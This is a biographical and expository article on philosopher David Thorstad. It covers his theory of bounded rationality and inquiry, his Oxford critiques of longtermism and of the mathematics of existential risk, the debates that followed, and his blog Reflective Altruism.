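# David Thorstad: career and work, from Harvard to Oxford and Vanderbilt

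## Who is David Thorstad, and what did he work on at Harvard?

David Thorstad is an American philosopher who studies how people with limited time, information and mental capacity ought to think. He is also an academic critic of longtermism and of leading arguments that AI threatens human survival. He received his doctorate from Harvard in May 2020 and that July became a postdoctoral fellow at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research institute that studied how to do the most good and was open from 2018 to 2025. He moved to Vanderbilt University in Nashville as an assistant professor in August 2023, according to a CV he posted in 2024. He also writes the blog *Reflective Altruism*.

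His main subject at Harvard was bounded rationality, the study of what rationality requires of agents with limited time, information and mental capacity. His work also draws on terms from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists accept some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or in strong versions the most important one. Longtermists worry especially about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

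### Education

Thorstad took a BA in philosophy and mathematics at Haverford College in 2012, after spending a year of the degree at Pembroke College, Oxford. He taught mathematics for a year at Lawrence International High School, then went to Harvard for his doctorate, though he spent a good part of it elsewhere. He was at the Australian National University (ANU) in the summers of 2017 and 2018, at the London School of Economics (LSE) for the academic year between them, and at GPI in the summer of 2019. A talk he gave at the LSE in February 2018 already had the title "Inquiry under bounds", so he worked on the project for at least two years before submitting it. At GPI he ran a reading group on bounded rationality and gave a talk called "Heuristics and longtermism", the earliest item on his CV that clearly combines his two subjects.

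Thorstad organised a 2019 workshop on bounded rationality with Branden Fitelson and the Harvard philosopher Ned Hall, whom he lists first among his referees. In 2019 Harvard gave him the Derek C. Bok Award, its highest prize for graduate teaching, which has five winners a year across the university. He also won two Harvard essay prizes: the Bechtel Prize (2019), for an essay on any philosophical topic, and the Francis Bowen Prize (2020), for one in moral or political philosophy.

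In an interview for the American Philosophical Association's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, Thorstad recalls that he used to be a Bayesian about everything. A Bayesian holds that rational belief comes in degrees, that these degrees obey the laws of probability, and that new evidence should shift them by a fixed rule. Reading about bounded rationality made him lose most of his faith in this view, though he says he has been slowly regaining it.

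### Blaming the theory

People regularly break the rules of logic, probability theory and decision theory. The usual verdict is that people are therefore irrational. Thorstad (2020), in *Inquiry Under Bounds*, his doctoral dissertation, argued that it is often better to "blame the theory": many of these apparent failures come from sensible inquiry by creatures with limited minds. (Inquiry here means the process of gathering evidence and reasoning in order to decide what to believe or do.)

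He later laid out the background in a series of posts for the Brains blog. He argues against what the philosopher Edward Stein called the Standard Picture, which holds that rationality is entirely a matter of consistency or coherence. On this view, your beliefs should not contradict one another, your degrees of belief should obey probability theory, and your preferences should satisfy the axioms of decision theory. Thorstad writes in *Inquiry under bounds (Part 2)* that mid-century economists took these rules to describe roughly how people actually think. Psychologists then collected evidence that people neglect base rates (how common something is to begin with), judge "A and B" more probable than A alone, and change their decisions when the same problem is reworded.

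Thorstad suspects that the fault lies with the rules rather than the people, because the Standard Picture holds toddlers, teenagers and toads to the same rules although their minds differ enormously. We don't judge physical action that way. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad (2023) points out that no one can have a duty to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, and that walking from Oxford to London may be foolish even for someone who can, because the train saves time and energy. He thinks that limited mental abilities, and the time and energy it takes to use them, should count in the same way when we judge thinking.

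A defender of the rules can reply that a sum is wrong however tired the person adding it up, so cognitive limits might excuse a mistake without making it any less of a mistake. There could then be two compatible kinds of assessment, one for ideal thinkers and one for limited ones. Thorstad leans toward a single standard of rationality that takes human limits into account, but he leaves open the possibility of two, and most of his arguments would still hold if there were. A change in what is being assessed matters more than this question.

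### From attitudes to processes

That change comes from Herbert Simon, the founding figure of the field. In 1976 Simon distinguished substantive rationality, which concerns the attitudes or choices a person reaches, from procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reaches them. He thought that a theory for limited agents had to concentrate on procedure, since limits of memory, attention and time affect the process of thinking first. He also compared human rationality to a pair of scissors, with the mind's capacities as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. Thorstad illustrated the environment's role in a 2020 APA interview. Betting on the tennis players whose names you recognise is a good way to predict Wimbledon, but it could be a terrible way to predict a charity match, where the famous names may be retired greats.

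In epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, philosophers have recently made a similar move under the name "zetetic epistemology". Falbo, in *The Zetetic*, describes it as an approach centred on the whole process of inquiry by which people form beliefs. Thorstad argues in *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* that this is one part of Simon's larger turn, and that practical philosophers, who study plans, intentions and preferences, still have to make theirs.

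Simon judged an outcome by the process that produced it, so a belief would be rational whenever it came from good deliberation. Thorstad assesses process and outcome separately, and he uses two stories to show why.

In one example, a security manager named Gertrude has seventeen hours of video of a suspected shoplifter. The first hour settles the matter, but she watches the other sixteen anyway. Her belief that the suspect is a thief is very well supported, but her inquiry was wasteful. In the other, a mildly curious man named Loeb wonders whether Mainz has more people than Lübeck. The first two dozen facts that come to mind all favour Mainz, so he stops there. Thorstad stipulates that everything Loeb knows, taken together, favours Lübeck. Loeb inquired sensibly but ended up with a belief that his total evidence does not support.

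If beliefs get their rational status from the inquiries that produce them, the ordinary view that rational beliefs fit the evidence conflicts with the ordinary view that Gertrude should have switched off the video. Thorstad keeps both views. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022)
treats cases like Loeb's as the problem of "rational irrationality". It also discusses a regress problem, which arises because choosing how to think takes thought, and so does choosing how to make that choice.

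This separation makes Thorstad's position softer than the dissertation's slogan. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024), he concedes that "blame the theory" is not quite right, because he never argues that the coherence rules are false as rules about attitudes. Loeb's belief may really be irrational. But Thorstad argues that Loeb could have avoided it only by inquiring irrationally, and that theorists have put too much effort into studying the belief and too little into studying the inquiry.

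### The theory in the 2024 book

Within a year of finishing his doctorate, Thorstad sent a full draft of a book to Oxford University Press. The editor, Peter Momtchiloff, advised him to wait until he had a stronger reputation, but then read a proposal, sent the manuscript to reviewers and offered a contract based on two positive reports. *Inquiry Under Bounds* (Thorstad 2024) is a 240-page open-access monograph. It keeps the dissertation's title and reworks the case for its theory, which Thorstad calls the reason-responsive consequentialist view.

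*Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)* gives the components. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one that promotes the most value, and Thorstad applies it to inquiry because inquiring is something people do. He measures value in expectation, using probabilities that come from the agent's total evidence. Written out, the expected value of an inquiry i is

EV(i) = Σ P(o | i, E) × V(o),

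where E is the agent's evidence, o ranges over the possible outcomes and V(o) is how good each one would be. An inquiry is right if no available alternative has a higher expected value. It is rational if it is right and the agent also pursues it for the reasons that make it right. (Someone who picks the best method by flipping a coin inquires rightly but not rationally.) V is broad: health, wealth, knowledge and understanding can all be good in themselves. And the formula applies to inquiries only. It gives nobody permission to believe whatever would be pleasant or useful.

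In an example with invented numbers, a shopper has compared two used cars and leans towards the blue one. Calling a mechanic would improve her decision by 1 unit of value on average, but would take time worth 3 units. The call has a net value of 1 − 3 = −2, so she should skip it and buy the blue car, even though her belief that it is better will have less support than it could have had. If she had noticed an odd noise from the brakes, the call might be worth 5 units, for a net value of +2, and skipping it would be irrational.

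Many epistemologists would say that the shopper may have done well *practically*, but that *epistemically* she ought to have made the call. Thorstad (2022), in *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry*, denies that there is a separate, purely epistemic "ought" about whether to inquire, and he calls this position epistemic nihilism for inquiry. He does not deny that the extra evidence has value, which is already in the sum as part of the 1 unit, or that knowledge can be a reason to inquire.

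Thorstad takes the arguments that persuaded philosophers to recognise epistemic norms for belief and examines whether they also apply to inquiry. One of them, from Thomas Kelly, is that practical reasons cannot move anyone to believe. Wanting to go to heaven can't make me believe in God, but it can move me to look for evidence that God exists, just as planning a picnic can move me to check the forecast. Another, from Nishi Shah, is that anyone asking whether to believe something always ends up asking whether it is true. Whether to *investigate* something depends instead on how much the answer matters, what finding out would take, and what else there is to do. Thorstad concludes that the familiar arguments fail for inquiry and in many cases support his view. His opponents therefore need a better argument, though he hasn't proved that none exists.

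In a published symposium on the book, which opens with Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Alexandra Peláez says that looking into a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time. But someone who does it anyway, she argues, can do it well or badly, by weighing the counterevidence or ignoring it. Thorstad replies that an inquiry can be good *as an inquiry* without this implying anything about how anyone ought to inquire. I think his reply is sound as far as it goes, but he grants much of what Peláez wanted, that there are standards for doing an inquiry well. They still disagree about whether those standards amount to an "ought".

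The same arithmetic applies to coherence. Suppose the shopper could check her new belief against her old ones, and that this would remove a contradiction, a benefit of 1 unit, but take effort worth 3. She would do better to leave the contradiction alone. Thorstad also holds that coherence can compete with accuracy, the subject of his paper "The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition". Suppose the shopper uses one rule of thumb for engines and another for bodywork, and each is right 90% of the time, but their answers sometimes clash. Switching to a single rule that is right 80% of the time would make her more coherent by removing the clashes, but she would be wrong more often.

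### Three arguments for the view

In his dissertation, Thorstad defended the theory by arguing that it accounts for duties to gather evidence and expand awareness, explains the value of rationality, and offers the best hope of vindicating apparent biases. Only the appeal to biases reappears among the book's main arguments, which he summarises in *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*.

Thorstad begins with minimal criteria. A theory for limited agents should handle tradeoffs and recommend more thought where more is at stake. It should also imply that much stereotyping is irrational, which is awkward because stereotypes resemble the quick rules of thumb (heuristics) that the theory counts as rational. Thorstad will defend someone who assumes that a tree in his home town is a pine, but not someone who assumes that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary, because the second assumption risks more harm.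 That is a consequentialist answer, and it works only if harm to other people counts in deciding whether a thought process was rational, which philosophers who want to keep ethics out of rationality will not accept.

The explanatory argument is that the view accounts for norms that other theories struggle with. One norm is that people should avoid junk beliefs, because forming them takes effort and memory has limited storage and retrieval. People should also show some partiality in how they think about their friends, and see some, but not all, of the logical consequences of their beliefs. Thorstad compares this last case to chess, where the rules determine the best move in every position, but no player could compute it, and it would be silly to call every player irrational.

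Thorstad also applies the vindicatory argument to laboratory experiments. People asked when George Washington was born may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and adjust backwards as they remember things about his age. Those who do this tend to stop too close to 1776, an error psychologists call anchoring bias. Thorstad argues that the procedure can be fully rational, since each further adjustment takes effort and the estimate is already near enough. He gives a similar account of the Wason selection task, in which people choose cards to turn over in order to test a hypothesis. Most people do badly when the task is judged as a test of logic, but much better when it is judged as a test of gathering useful evidence under uncertainty.

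### Objections

The philosopher Jennifer Carr argued in 2022 that theories of bounded rationality are conventionalist and too sensitive to context, and Thorstad replied the following year. A convention, in Carr's sense, is a regularity that helps people coordinate where another regularity would have done just as well. Her example was Sinan Dogramaci's "epistemic communism", on which a society praises and blames reasoning to get everyone to use the same belief-forming rules, so that people can trust one another's testimony. Many sets of rules would serve this purpose, so the choice among them is arbitrary. Thorstad grants this about Dogramaci's theory but denies that the theory has much to do with bounded rationality. He seems right that a theorist can take human limits seriously and still say that people should think in whatever way best promotes accuracy, or value, and this answers the charge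 of conventionalism.

The complaint about context is harder to answer. Carr lists limitations that seem to lower the bar for rationality, such as slow processing and limited storage, and others that don't, such as delusional reasoning and an inflated opinion of one's own driving. She doubts that any way of drawing the line between them is privileged. Thorstad draws it at cognitive architecture, the parts of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. A theory should therefore hold the capacity of working memory fixed, but not which beliefs are currently in it. A delusional train of thought isn't part of the architecture either, because the same mind could have reasoned otherwise.

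Thorstad's proposal classifies Carr's examples well, using a distinction that cognitive scientists already draw. But he admits that the line isn't perfectly sharp, and that theorists must describe an individual's architecture in enough detail to capture its costs and processing power. It's unclear how much detail is enough. For example, a sleepless night slows a person down for a day, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as fixed. Carr's worry still applies to cases like this, though in a smaller form.

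In the Syndicate symposium, Z Quanbeck objects that the book's standard for rational inquiry conflicts with its aim of showing that ordinary thinkers are often rational. Thorstad holds that an inquiry is rational only if nothing else the agent could do would be better, all things considered. But most people spend a lot of time on questions like celebrity gossip when they could be finding out how to help others. So most inquiry looks irrational by his standard, however cleverly people anchor and adjust. Quanbeck proposes recognising several kinds of rationality, so that an inquiry can be epistemically rational, or rational for the agent's own ends, without being the best use of her time.

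Thorstad answers that every maximising theory is hard to comply with, that people can often find good options even when they can't find the best, and that extra kinds of rationality would bring extra demands. He says he likes a good meal and does not want epistemic rationality to require him to live like Derek Parfit, who ate cold food and read philosophy while brushing his teeth. He also mentions theories on which acts can be more or less rational. This may be the most promising reply, but it would weaken the vindication. It would show that people who use heuristics are often *fairly* rational, but not that they do exactly what rationality requires.

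The third respondent, Jeremy Shipley, is friendlier. He agrees that only evidence can be a reason for belief, but suggests that practical concerns can affect how much evidence is enough. Thorstad replies that the book is compatible with this.

### The Inquiry Network

Thorstad founded the Inquiry Network in 2020, the year he left Harvard, and runs it with Dennis Whitcomb and Arianna Falbo. Members meet on Zoom every two weeks during the academic year to discuss unfinished papers on any aspect of inquiry, from its ethics to its history. The organisers turn away papers that a journal has already accepted. The current series, listed on PhilEvents as *Inquiry Network WIP Talks*, runs from September to December 15, 2026. The group has also met in person. The programme for Vanderbilt University's *Inquiry Network Workshop* included talks by Whitcomb on a counterpart of testimonial injustice in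 asking questions and by Quanbeck on structural norms of inquiry.

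## What did he do at Oxford, and why did he come to doubt longtermism?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was two years old when Thorstad joined it. Its staff were philosophers, economists and psychologists who gave equal weight to everyone's good. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, one of the leading academic defenders of longtermism, directed the institute while he was there. The institute says it held 20 academic workshops before it closed at the end of July 2025.

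Thorstad stayed for three years and developed his criticisms of longtermism while working with people whose views he was criticising. From October 2020 he also held an unpaid junior research fellowship at Kellogg College, Oxford. His CV lists him as an organiser of the fifth to twelfth Oxford workshops on global priorities research, most of them with the economist Loren Fryxell. He also ran reading groups on social justice and longtermism with Christian Tarsney (2020), the scope of longtermism with Tarsney and Greaves (2021), and critiques of effective altruism with Jacob Barrett (2023).

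In an October 2025 interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad said that longtermism was "mostly a job" at first, because working on it was part of the postdoc. He kept working on it because he thinks the idea is influential and important to get right. He sympathises with the thought that the future matters, but much less with the claim that improving the long-term future is the most important thing anyone can do now. He wants people to spend more time and money on today's pressing problems. He gives his reasons in the papers he began at Oxford.

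### Policies that are good enough

One of those papers, Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022), is about how governments should plan for the long term when they know very little about it. It examines a rule that engineers and policy analysts use under "deep uncertainty", when people can list several plausible futures but can't say which are more likely, or know only that they don't know. Andreas Mogensen was GPI's assistant director for philosophy from 2019, according to his University of Oxford page.

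Their main example is a climate study from 2000 by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a mix of the two. Robalino and Lempert chose 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions about the economy, rather than a single best guess, and used them to build a range of scenarios. In each scenario they measured a policy's regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best policy for that scenario. The mix could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and there were large gains from scale or from learning about the new technology.

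Under robust satisficing, a policy-maker chooses the option that does *well enough* across the widest range of plausible futures. The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, who used it for a way of searching through options one at a time, whereas here all the options are available from the start. A policy-maker can also apply the rule to probabilities. Let R be the set of probability assignments that the evidence allows, and let S(o) be the part of R on which option o has a satisfactory expected value. The policy-maker then chooses the option with the largest S(o).

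The rule is attractive because a policy with the highest expected value on somebody's best guess could be disastrous on other guesses that fit the evidence equally well. But finding the "largest" portion of R requires a way to measure portions, and such a measure looks like a probability distribution over probability distributions. Averaging over it would give a single probability for every event, which deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that a measure on R is a probability only if exactly one member of R is correct, whereas many philosophers think the right response to thin evidence is the whole imprecise set. They admit that this doesn't help when the rule ranges over possible futures rather than probability distributions, because exactly one future will happen.

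They also use voting theory to explain why a policy-maker should want "good enough" across many cases rather than "best" in as many as possible. Suppose each probability assignment votes for its favourite policy, and the mixed policy beats the tax by 60% to 40%. If the mixed policy is then split into two versions with different subsidies, and its votes divide evenly, the tax wins with 40% to each version's 30%, though nothing about the policies has changed. Approval voting, in which each voter supports every acceptable option, avoids this problem. The problem matters for policy because analysts can divide any option into as many versions as they like.

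The defence works only if the standard for "acceptable" stays fixed when options are added, so Mogensen and Thorstad reject the regret standard that analysts like Lempert normally use. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it, but the policies' regret scores would not reflect that. Their conclusion is tentative because, although they have shown that "good enough" beats "best most often", some other voting method might beat both.

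### High risk, low reward

In his next paper on the long term, Thorstad granted longtermists the precise probabilities that deep uncertainty calls into question. Many longtermists hold that existential risk is very high, a view Thorstad calls existential risk pessimism. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Many also hold the astronomical value thesis, the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomically great value. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that pessimism counts against this thesis, even though people usually have more reason to deal with a likely threat than an unlikely one.

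He grants his opponents' ethical assumptions, so his argument is compatible with consequentialism, with maximising expected value, and with totalism, the view that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains. He was independently sympathetic to consequentialism, since his theory of inquiry is consequentialist and uses expected value. But he also grants these assumptions partly because he wants an argument that could persuade a committed pessimist.

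He starts from a model of Ord's. Each century that humanity survives has value v, each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has value. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century this is 4v, and at 0.1% it is 999v.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century goes up by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

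(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

The risk r cancels out because a pessimist, who thinks r is high, sees more danger to remove but a shorter future to save. With r = 20% and f = 10%, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%, and survivors can expect five centuries in all, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. With r = 2%, the same proportional cut adds only 0.2 percentage points, but survivors can expect 50 centuries, so the gain is again 0.1v.

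Eliminating this century's existential risk would gain only v, the value of a century of human life. Removing a tenth of that risk would still do a huge amount of good, but nobody expects an ordinary project to do so. A project that removed a trillionth of it would gain a trillionth of v, and Thorstad says that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

He then changes the model in ways that might help the pessimist. Perhaps later centuries will be more valuable, because more people will live in them and live better. The table gives the gain from cutting this century's risk by 10% if value stays constant, grows in proportion to the number of centuries, or grows with the square of that number.

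| Risk per century | 20% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant value | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5,000,000v |

Growth can produce astronomical numbers, but only for people who think the risk is low. Assuming that the risk falls in every century at once doesn't help much either. If risk starts at 20%, cutting it by 10% in every century gains five-ninths of v, and cutting it by 90% gains 45v.

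The time of perils hypothesis does help. It holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If this century's risk is still 20% but the risk drops to 0.1% per century afterwards, survivors can expect 1,000 more centuries instead of five. The same 10% cut then gains 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v, 200 times as much as before. If the later risk were one in a million per century, the cut would gain 20,000v.

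The perilous period also has to be short for the gain to be large. With the later risk at 0.1%, the gain is 16v if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten, and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of death every day. One faces it for a weekend and should spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

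### Will the danger pass?

Pessimists think risk is high because people have invented powerful technologies. Later technologies will probably be even more powerful, so pessimists need a reason to expect risk to fall. Thorstad examines three such reasons.

Sagan, Elon Musk and others have hoped that settling other planets would make humanity safe. Thorstad agrees that it would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural risks this century at one in 10,000, a tiny part of the one-in-six total risk he estimates. Most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics and AI, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop an AI able to take over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but they are many millennia away, and the pessimist's argument requires the danger to end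 soon.

In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner used an economic model to argue that existential risk can rise and then fall as people get richer. Some economists think pollution follows a similar path, called an environmental Kuznets curve, as countries get richer. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption raises risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people become richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so the best policy moves labour and research into safety, under some conditions fast enough to push risk towards zero.

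Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has several doubts. Most pessimists blame technology for the danger, not consumption. Results about consumption may not carry over to technology, because the safety sector in the model uses technology too. Safety research can also create new dangers. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. Finally, Aschenbrenner's result assumes that societies spend optimally, but every country would prefer that others pay for a global benefit.

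Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord describes humanity as a young agent that could acquire "civilizational virtues" such as patience and unity. Thorstad complains that Ord says little about why this should happen or how much it would lower risk, and tries to estimate the effect of unity himself. He argues that a world government would protect twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, and so would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. He says this is orders of magnitude too little. This step from motivation to risk is weaker than the rest of his argument, because a twentyfold increase in motivation could reduce risk by much more or much less than twentyfold.

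He finds the arguments he discusses inconclusive. In a footnote, he sets aside another argument as too complicated for one paper: AI might end the time of perils by bringing civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a large omission, since many longtermists now expect that if safety comes, it will come from AI.

### Mistakes in the mathematics, and the scope of longtermism

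In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a working paper that *Ethics* published in 2024 without the "Three", Thorstad (2023) argues that leading estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are much too high. One mistake is to work with cumulative risk, the total over the whole future, instead of the risk in each period. For humanity to have even a 1% chance of lasting a million centuries, the average risk must stay below about one in 200,000 per century, and later generations would have to keep it there. Another mistake is to ignore background risk. Someone who considers only a 1% risk per century from pandemics will expect survivors to get 100 centuries, but if all risks together come to 20% per century, they can expect only five. Finally, estimates often neglect population dynamics by assuming that people will fill whatever space and resources they have,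 although birth rates have tended to fall as countries grow richer.

In "The scope of longtermism", a paper accepted by the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, Thorstad asks how often the best available act is one that does most of its good in the far future. He thinks this is rare. The effects of most acts fade quickly; he mentions that Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. When effects last, they are so hard to predict that the possible good and bad ones may cancel out in expectation. And even if some act would greatly improve the far future, people may not know which one. He allows exceptions, including the US Congress's decision to pay for the Spaceguard Survey, which tracks asteroids.

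### Replies

Mathers put that question to the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025, in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. The sharpest answer came from the economist Philip Trammell, a GPI affiliate, who said that others had refuted every important argument in these papers before Thorstad wrote them. His example was "The scope of longtermism". Greaves and William MacAskill had already argued that a dollar given to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long term as a dollar given to the best global health charity does in the short term. If so, whenever someone is deciding where to give a dollar, the best option does most of its good in the far future, and people make many such decisions.

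Karthik Tadepalli objected that longtermists mostly fund work on AI rather than asteroid monitoring, and that Thorstad's worries about prediction apply much more strongly to AI. Trammell replied that he was defending only the claim about scope. He seems to be right on that narrow point, because one good option is enough, however unusual it is. But another commenter pointed out that the case for asteroid monitoring gets weaker if AI is likely to kill everyone soon, since there would be little future left to protect. "High risk, low reward" uses the same reasoning, which suggests that Thorstad's papers make a stronger case together than "The scope of longtermism" does alone.

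Another participant, Ryan Greenblatt, argued that low birth rates won't last, because natural selection favours people who have more children, and that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Leonard Dung pointed to Tarsney's paper "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism", which allows for uncertainty about the model itself. Tarsney finds that longtermism does well if we just maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it does so only because of minuscule chances of enormous payoffs. One participant said that no major reply to Thorstad had appeared since he published. Trammell said this was because longtermist philosophers saw little to answer at first, and most had moved on to AI by the time Thorstad's arguments caught on.

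That October, Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) gave a more general reply in *Rule high stakes in, not out*. He argues that a longtermist doesn't need the time of perils hypothesis to be true, or even probable. Suppose someone is 99% confident in the model with constant risk, where a 10% cut gains 0.1v, and gives a 1% probability to the version where risk falls to one in a million and the cut gains 20,000v. The expected gain is about 200v, nearly all of it from the model she thinks is almost certainly wrong. So showing that the arguments for a time of perils are inconclusive doesn't show that the expected stakes are low. Yetter Chappell says that Thorstad missed this, and the criticism seems correct for the 2023 paper. Thorstad carefully worked out the value under each model but did not average over his own uncertainty about which one was right.

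A commenter on Yetter Chappell's post objected that a long future requires implausibly tiny risks in every later century, but withdrew the objection after realising that risk could fall slowly, for example from one in five this century to one in six the next, then one in seven, and so on. The expected length of the future is then infinite in theory, but it accumulates so slowly that the next billion years contribute only about 58 centuries. Such a slow decline gives the future astronomical value only if later centuries are also worth far more than this one.

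Thorstad (2025) replied that December in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, where he calls Yetter Chappell's move the "nontrivial probability gambit" and says that it replaces evidence with a convenient number. He says anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He considers the time of perils hypothesis less silly, but the versions that produce huge values combine several strong claims: risk is 10–20% this century, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad says it isn't obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

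In the comments, Yetter Chappell replied that his 1% was only an illustration of how expected value works, and that the carols are far less credible than a time of perils. He has a point about the carols, since people want to avoid extinction and will work to prevent it, whereas nobody is working to make carols compulsory. On the numbers above, the perils model dominates unless its probability is below about one in 200,000. Thorstad's reply gives reasons to be cautious about assigning it a higher probability than that, but no positive argument for a lower one.

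His other answer is that longtermists can make this move only a limited number of times. He said on the podcast Bio(un)ethical, in the episode *#18 David Thorstad*, that whenever he presents a paper, somebody asks whether they could accept its argument and still be a longtermist. Often they could, but a longtermist who gives up eight orders of magnitude over population and nine over the time of perils has given up seventeen, and Thorstad takes the usual claim to be that longtermist projects are only ten or fifteen orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. He calls this strategy "shedding zeros" and has organised his book manuscript, *Beyond Longtermism*, around it.

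How well it works depends on how large the initial estimate is. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) starts from a possible future of 10⁵² people. If that future has a 0.01% chance of happening, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ saves 10²⁸ lives in expectation. Dividing that by 10¹⁷ still leaves 10¹¹ lives. Thorstad would say that the 10⁵² figure needs evidence too, and that nobody should base policy on chances this small. But the second reply objects to maximising expected value, which he deliberately left unchallenged in "High risk, low reward".

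### Essays on Longtermism

Thorstad kept working with his GPI colleagues after he left. He edited *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025) with Greaves and Barrett. Barrett had been a senior research fellow at GPI and, according to Barrett's CV, moved to Vanderbilt in the same month as Thorstad. The book includes the Greaves and MacAskill paper that Trammell relied on, and a chapter that develops a dilemma of Thorstad's: if the future is safe, there is little need to protect it, and if it is in great danger, there is less of it to protect.

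Another chapter, by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, questions whether longtermists should focus on preventing extinction. In standard economic models of population, saving lives and adding enough capital to support the people saved makes the population permanently larger. Under very simple assumptions, this could do more good per dollar than reducing extinction risk.

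## Why did he start a blog, and what has he done since moving to Vanderbilt?

Thorstad wrote his papers on longtermism for philosophers. In December 2022, eight months before he left GPI, he started the *Ineffective Altruism Blog* to write for effective altruists as well. He announced it in *New blog* (Thorstad, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He said he liked many things about effective altruism but wanted to discuss some views and practices he didn't like, in the hope of changing them.

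He seems to have expected people to take the blog as mockery. He said in advance that he wasn't trying to ridicule the movement, destroy it or persuade anyone to leave. He also listed his connections with it, which included his job and workshops at GPI, consulting for the large funder Open Philanthropy, and prizes for his forum posts. He added that he was writing in a personal capacity and disagreed strongly with some of his colleagues.

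The title caused trouble anyway. Noah Scales, commenting on the announcement, called the title misleading because the early posts on climate change mostly used one effective altruist's report to correct another's book. In *Blog update*, posted in May 2023, Thorstad (2023) explained that the name "hit much harder" than he had intended. It also overlapped with older online discussions he didn't want to be associated with. He had renamed the blog *Reflective Altruism*, though he didn't finish moving it to a matching web address until 2024.

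Thorstad originally planned to write two or three short blog posts a week, but he found that readers preferred fewer, longer ones, so he settled on one post of 3,000 to 5,000 words a week. In 2024 he cut this to one every two weeks. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) said that after starting a new job he was no longer confident he could write a good post every week.

Although most of his readers are effective altruists, Thorstad says he isn't one. For that reason he has been reluctant to publish the posts themselves on the Effective Altruism Forum, but he is happy for readers to copy them there. In December 2025 an account named "Unofficial Reflective Altruism Cross-Poster" was doing this.

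### What the blog covers

Thorstad writes his blog posts in numbered series, and he may go a year before adding to one. In several of them he explains his own papers to people who don't read journals. The series on "High risk, low reward" has nine parts. He considers his academic work much better than his blogging and uses the blog partly to bring readers to that work.

In "Papers I learned from", he presents other philosophers' work. One post covers Harry Lloyd's argument that it can be permissible to give future welfare somewhat less weight just because it is in the future. Another covers Richard Pettigrew's argument that risk-averse longtermists may have reason to hasten human extinction rather than prevent it. Thorstad then featured a reply by Nikhil Venkatesh and Kacper Kowalczyk.

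The longest series is "Exaggerating the risks", which had 17 parts by the end of 2024. It begins with climate change, where Thorstad argues that Toby Ord did not adequately support his estimate of climate risk in *The Precipice*. He then uses a long report by John Halstead to go through crop failure, heat stress, sea-level rise, tipping points and a runaway greenhouse effect, and finds no credible scientific basis for a large estimate of existential risk from climate change in the near term. After three posts on AI, he spends nine on engineered pandemics. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* deals with Ord's worry that as more people become able to use biotechnology, one of them may want to kill everybody.

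Thorstad concludes from the climate posts that estimates of existential risk can be too high by several orders of magnitude, and that the evidence behind them is sometimes very thin. He also describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which people worry most about the risks that are hardest to check.

He can be overconfident himself. In his posts on pandemics, he wrote that experts widely consider existential risk from biology to be quite low this century. A reader who generally admires his work objected that he had cited only some health researchers at King's College, a panel that one of them convened, and one other group of authors. The reader allowed that Thorstad might still be right, but the objection is a good one because three small groups can't establish what most experts think.

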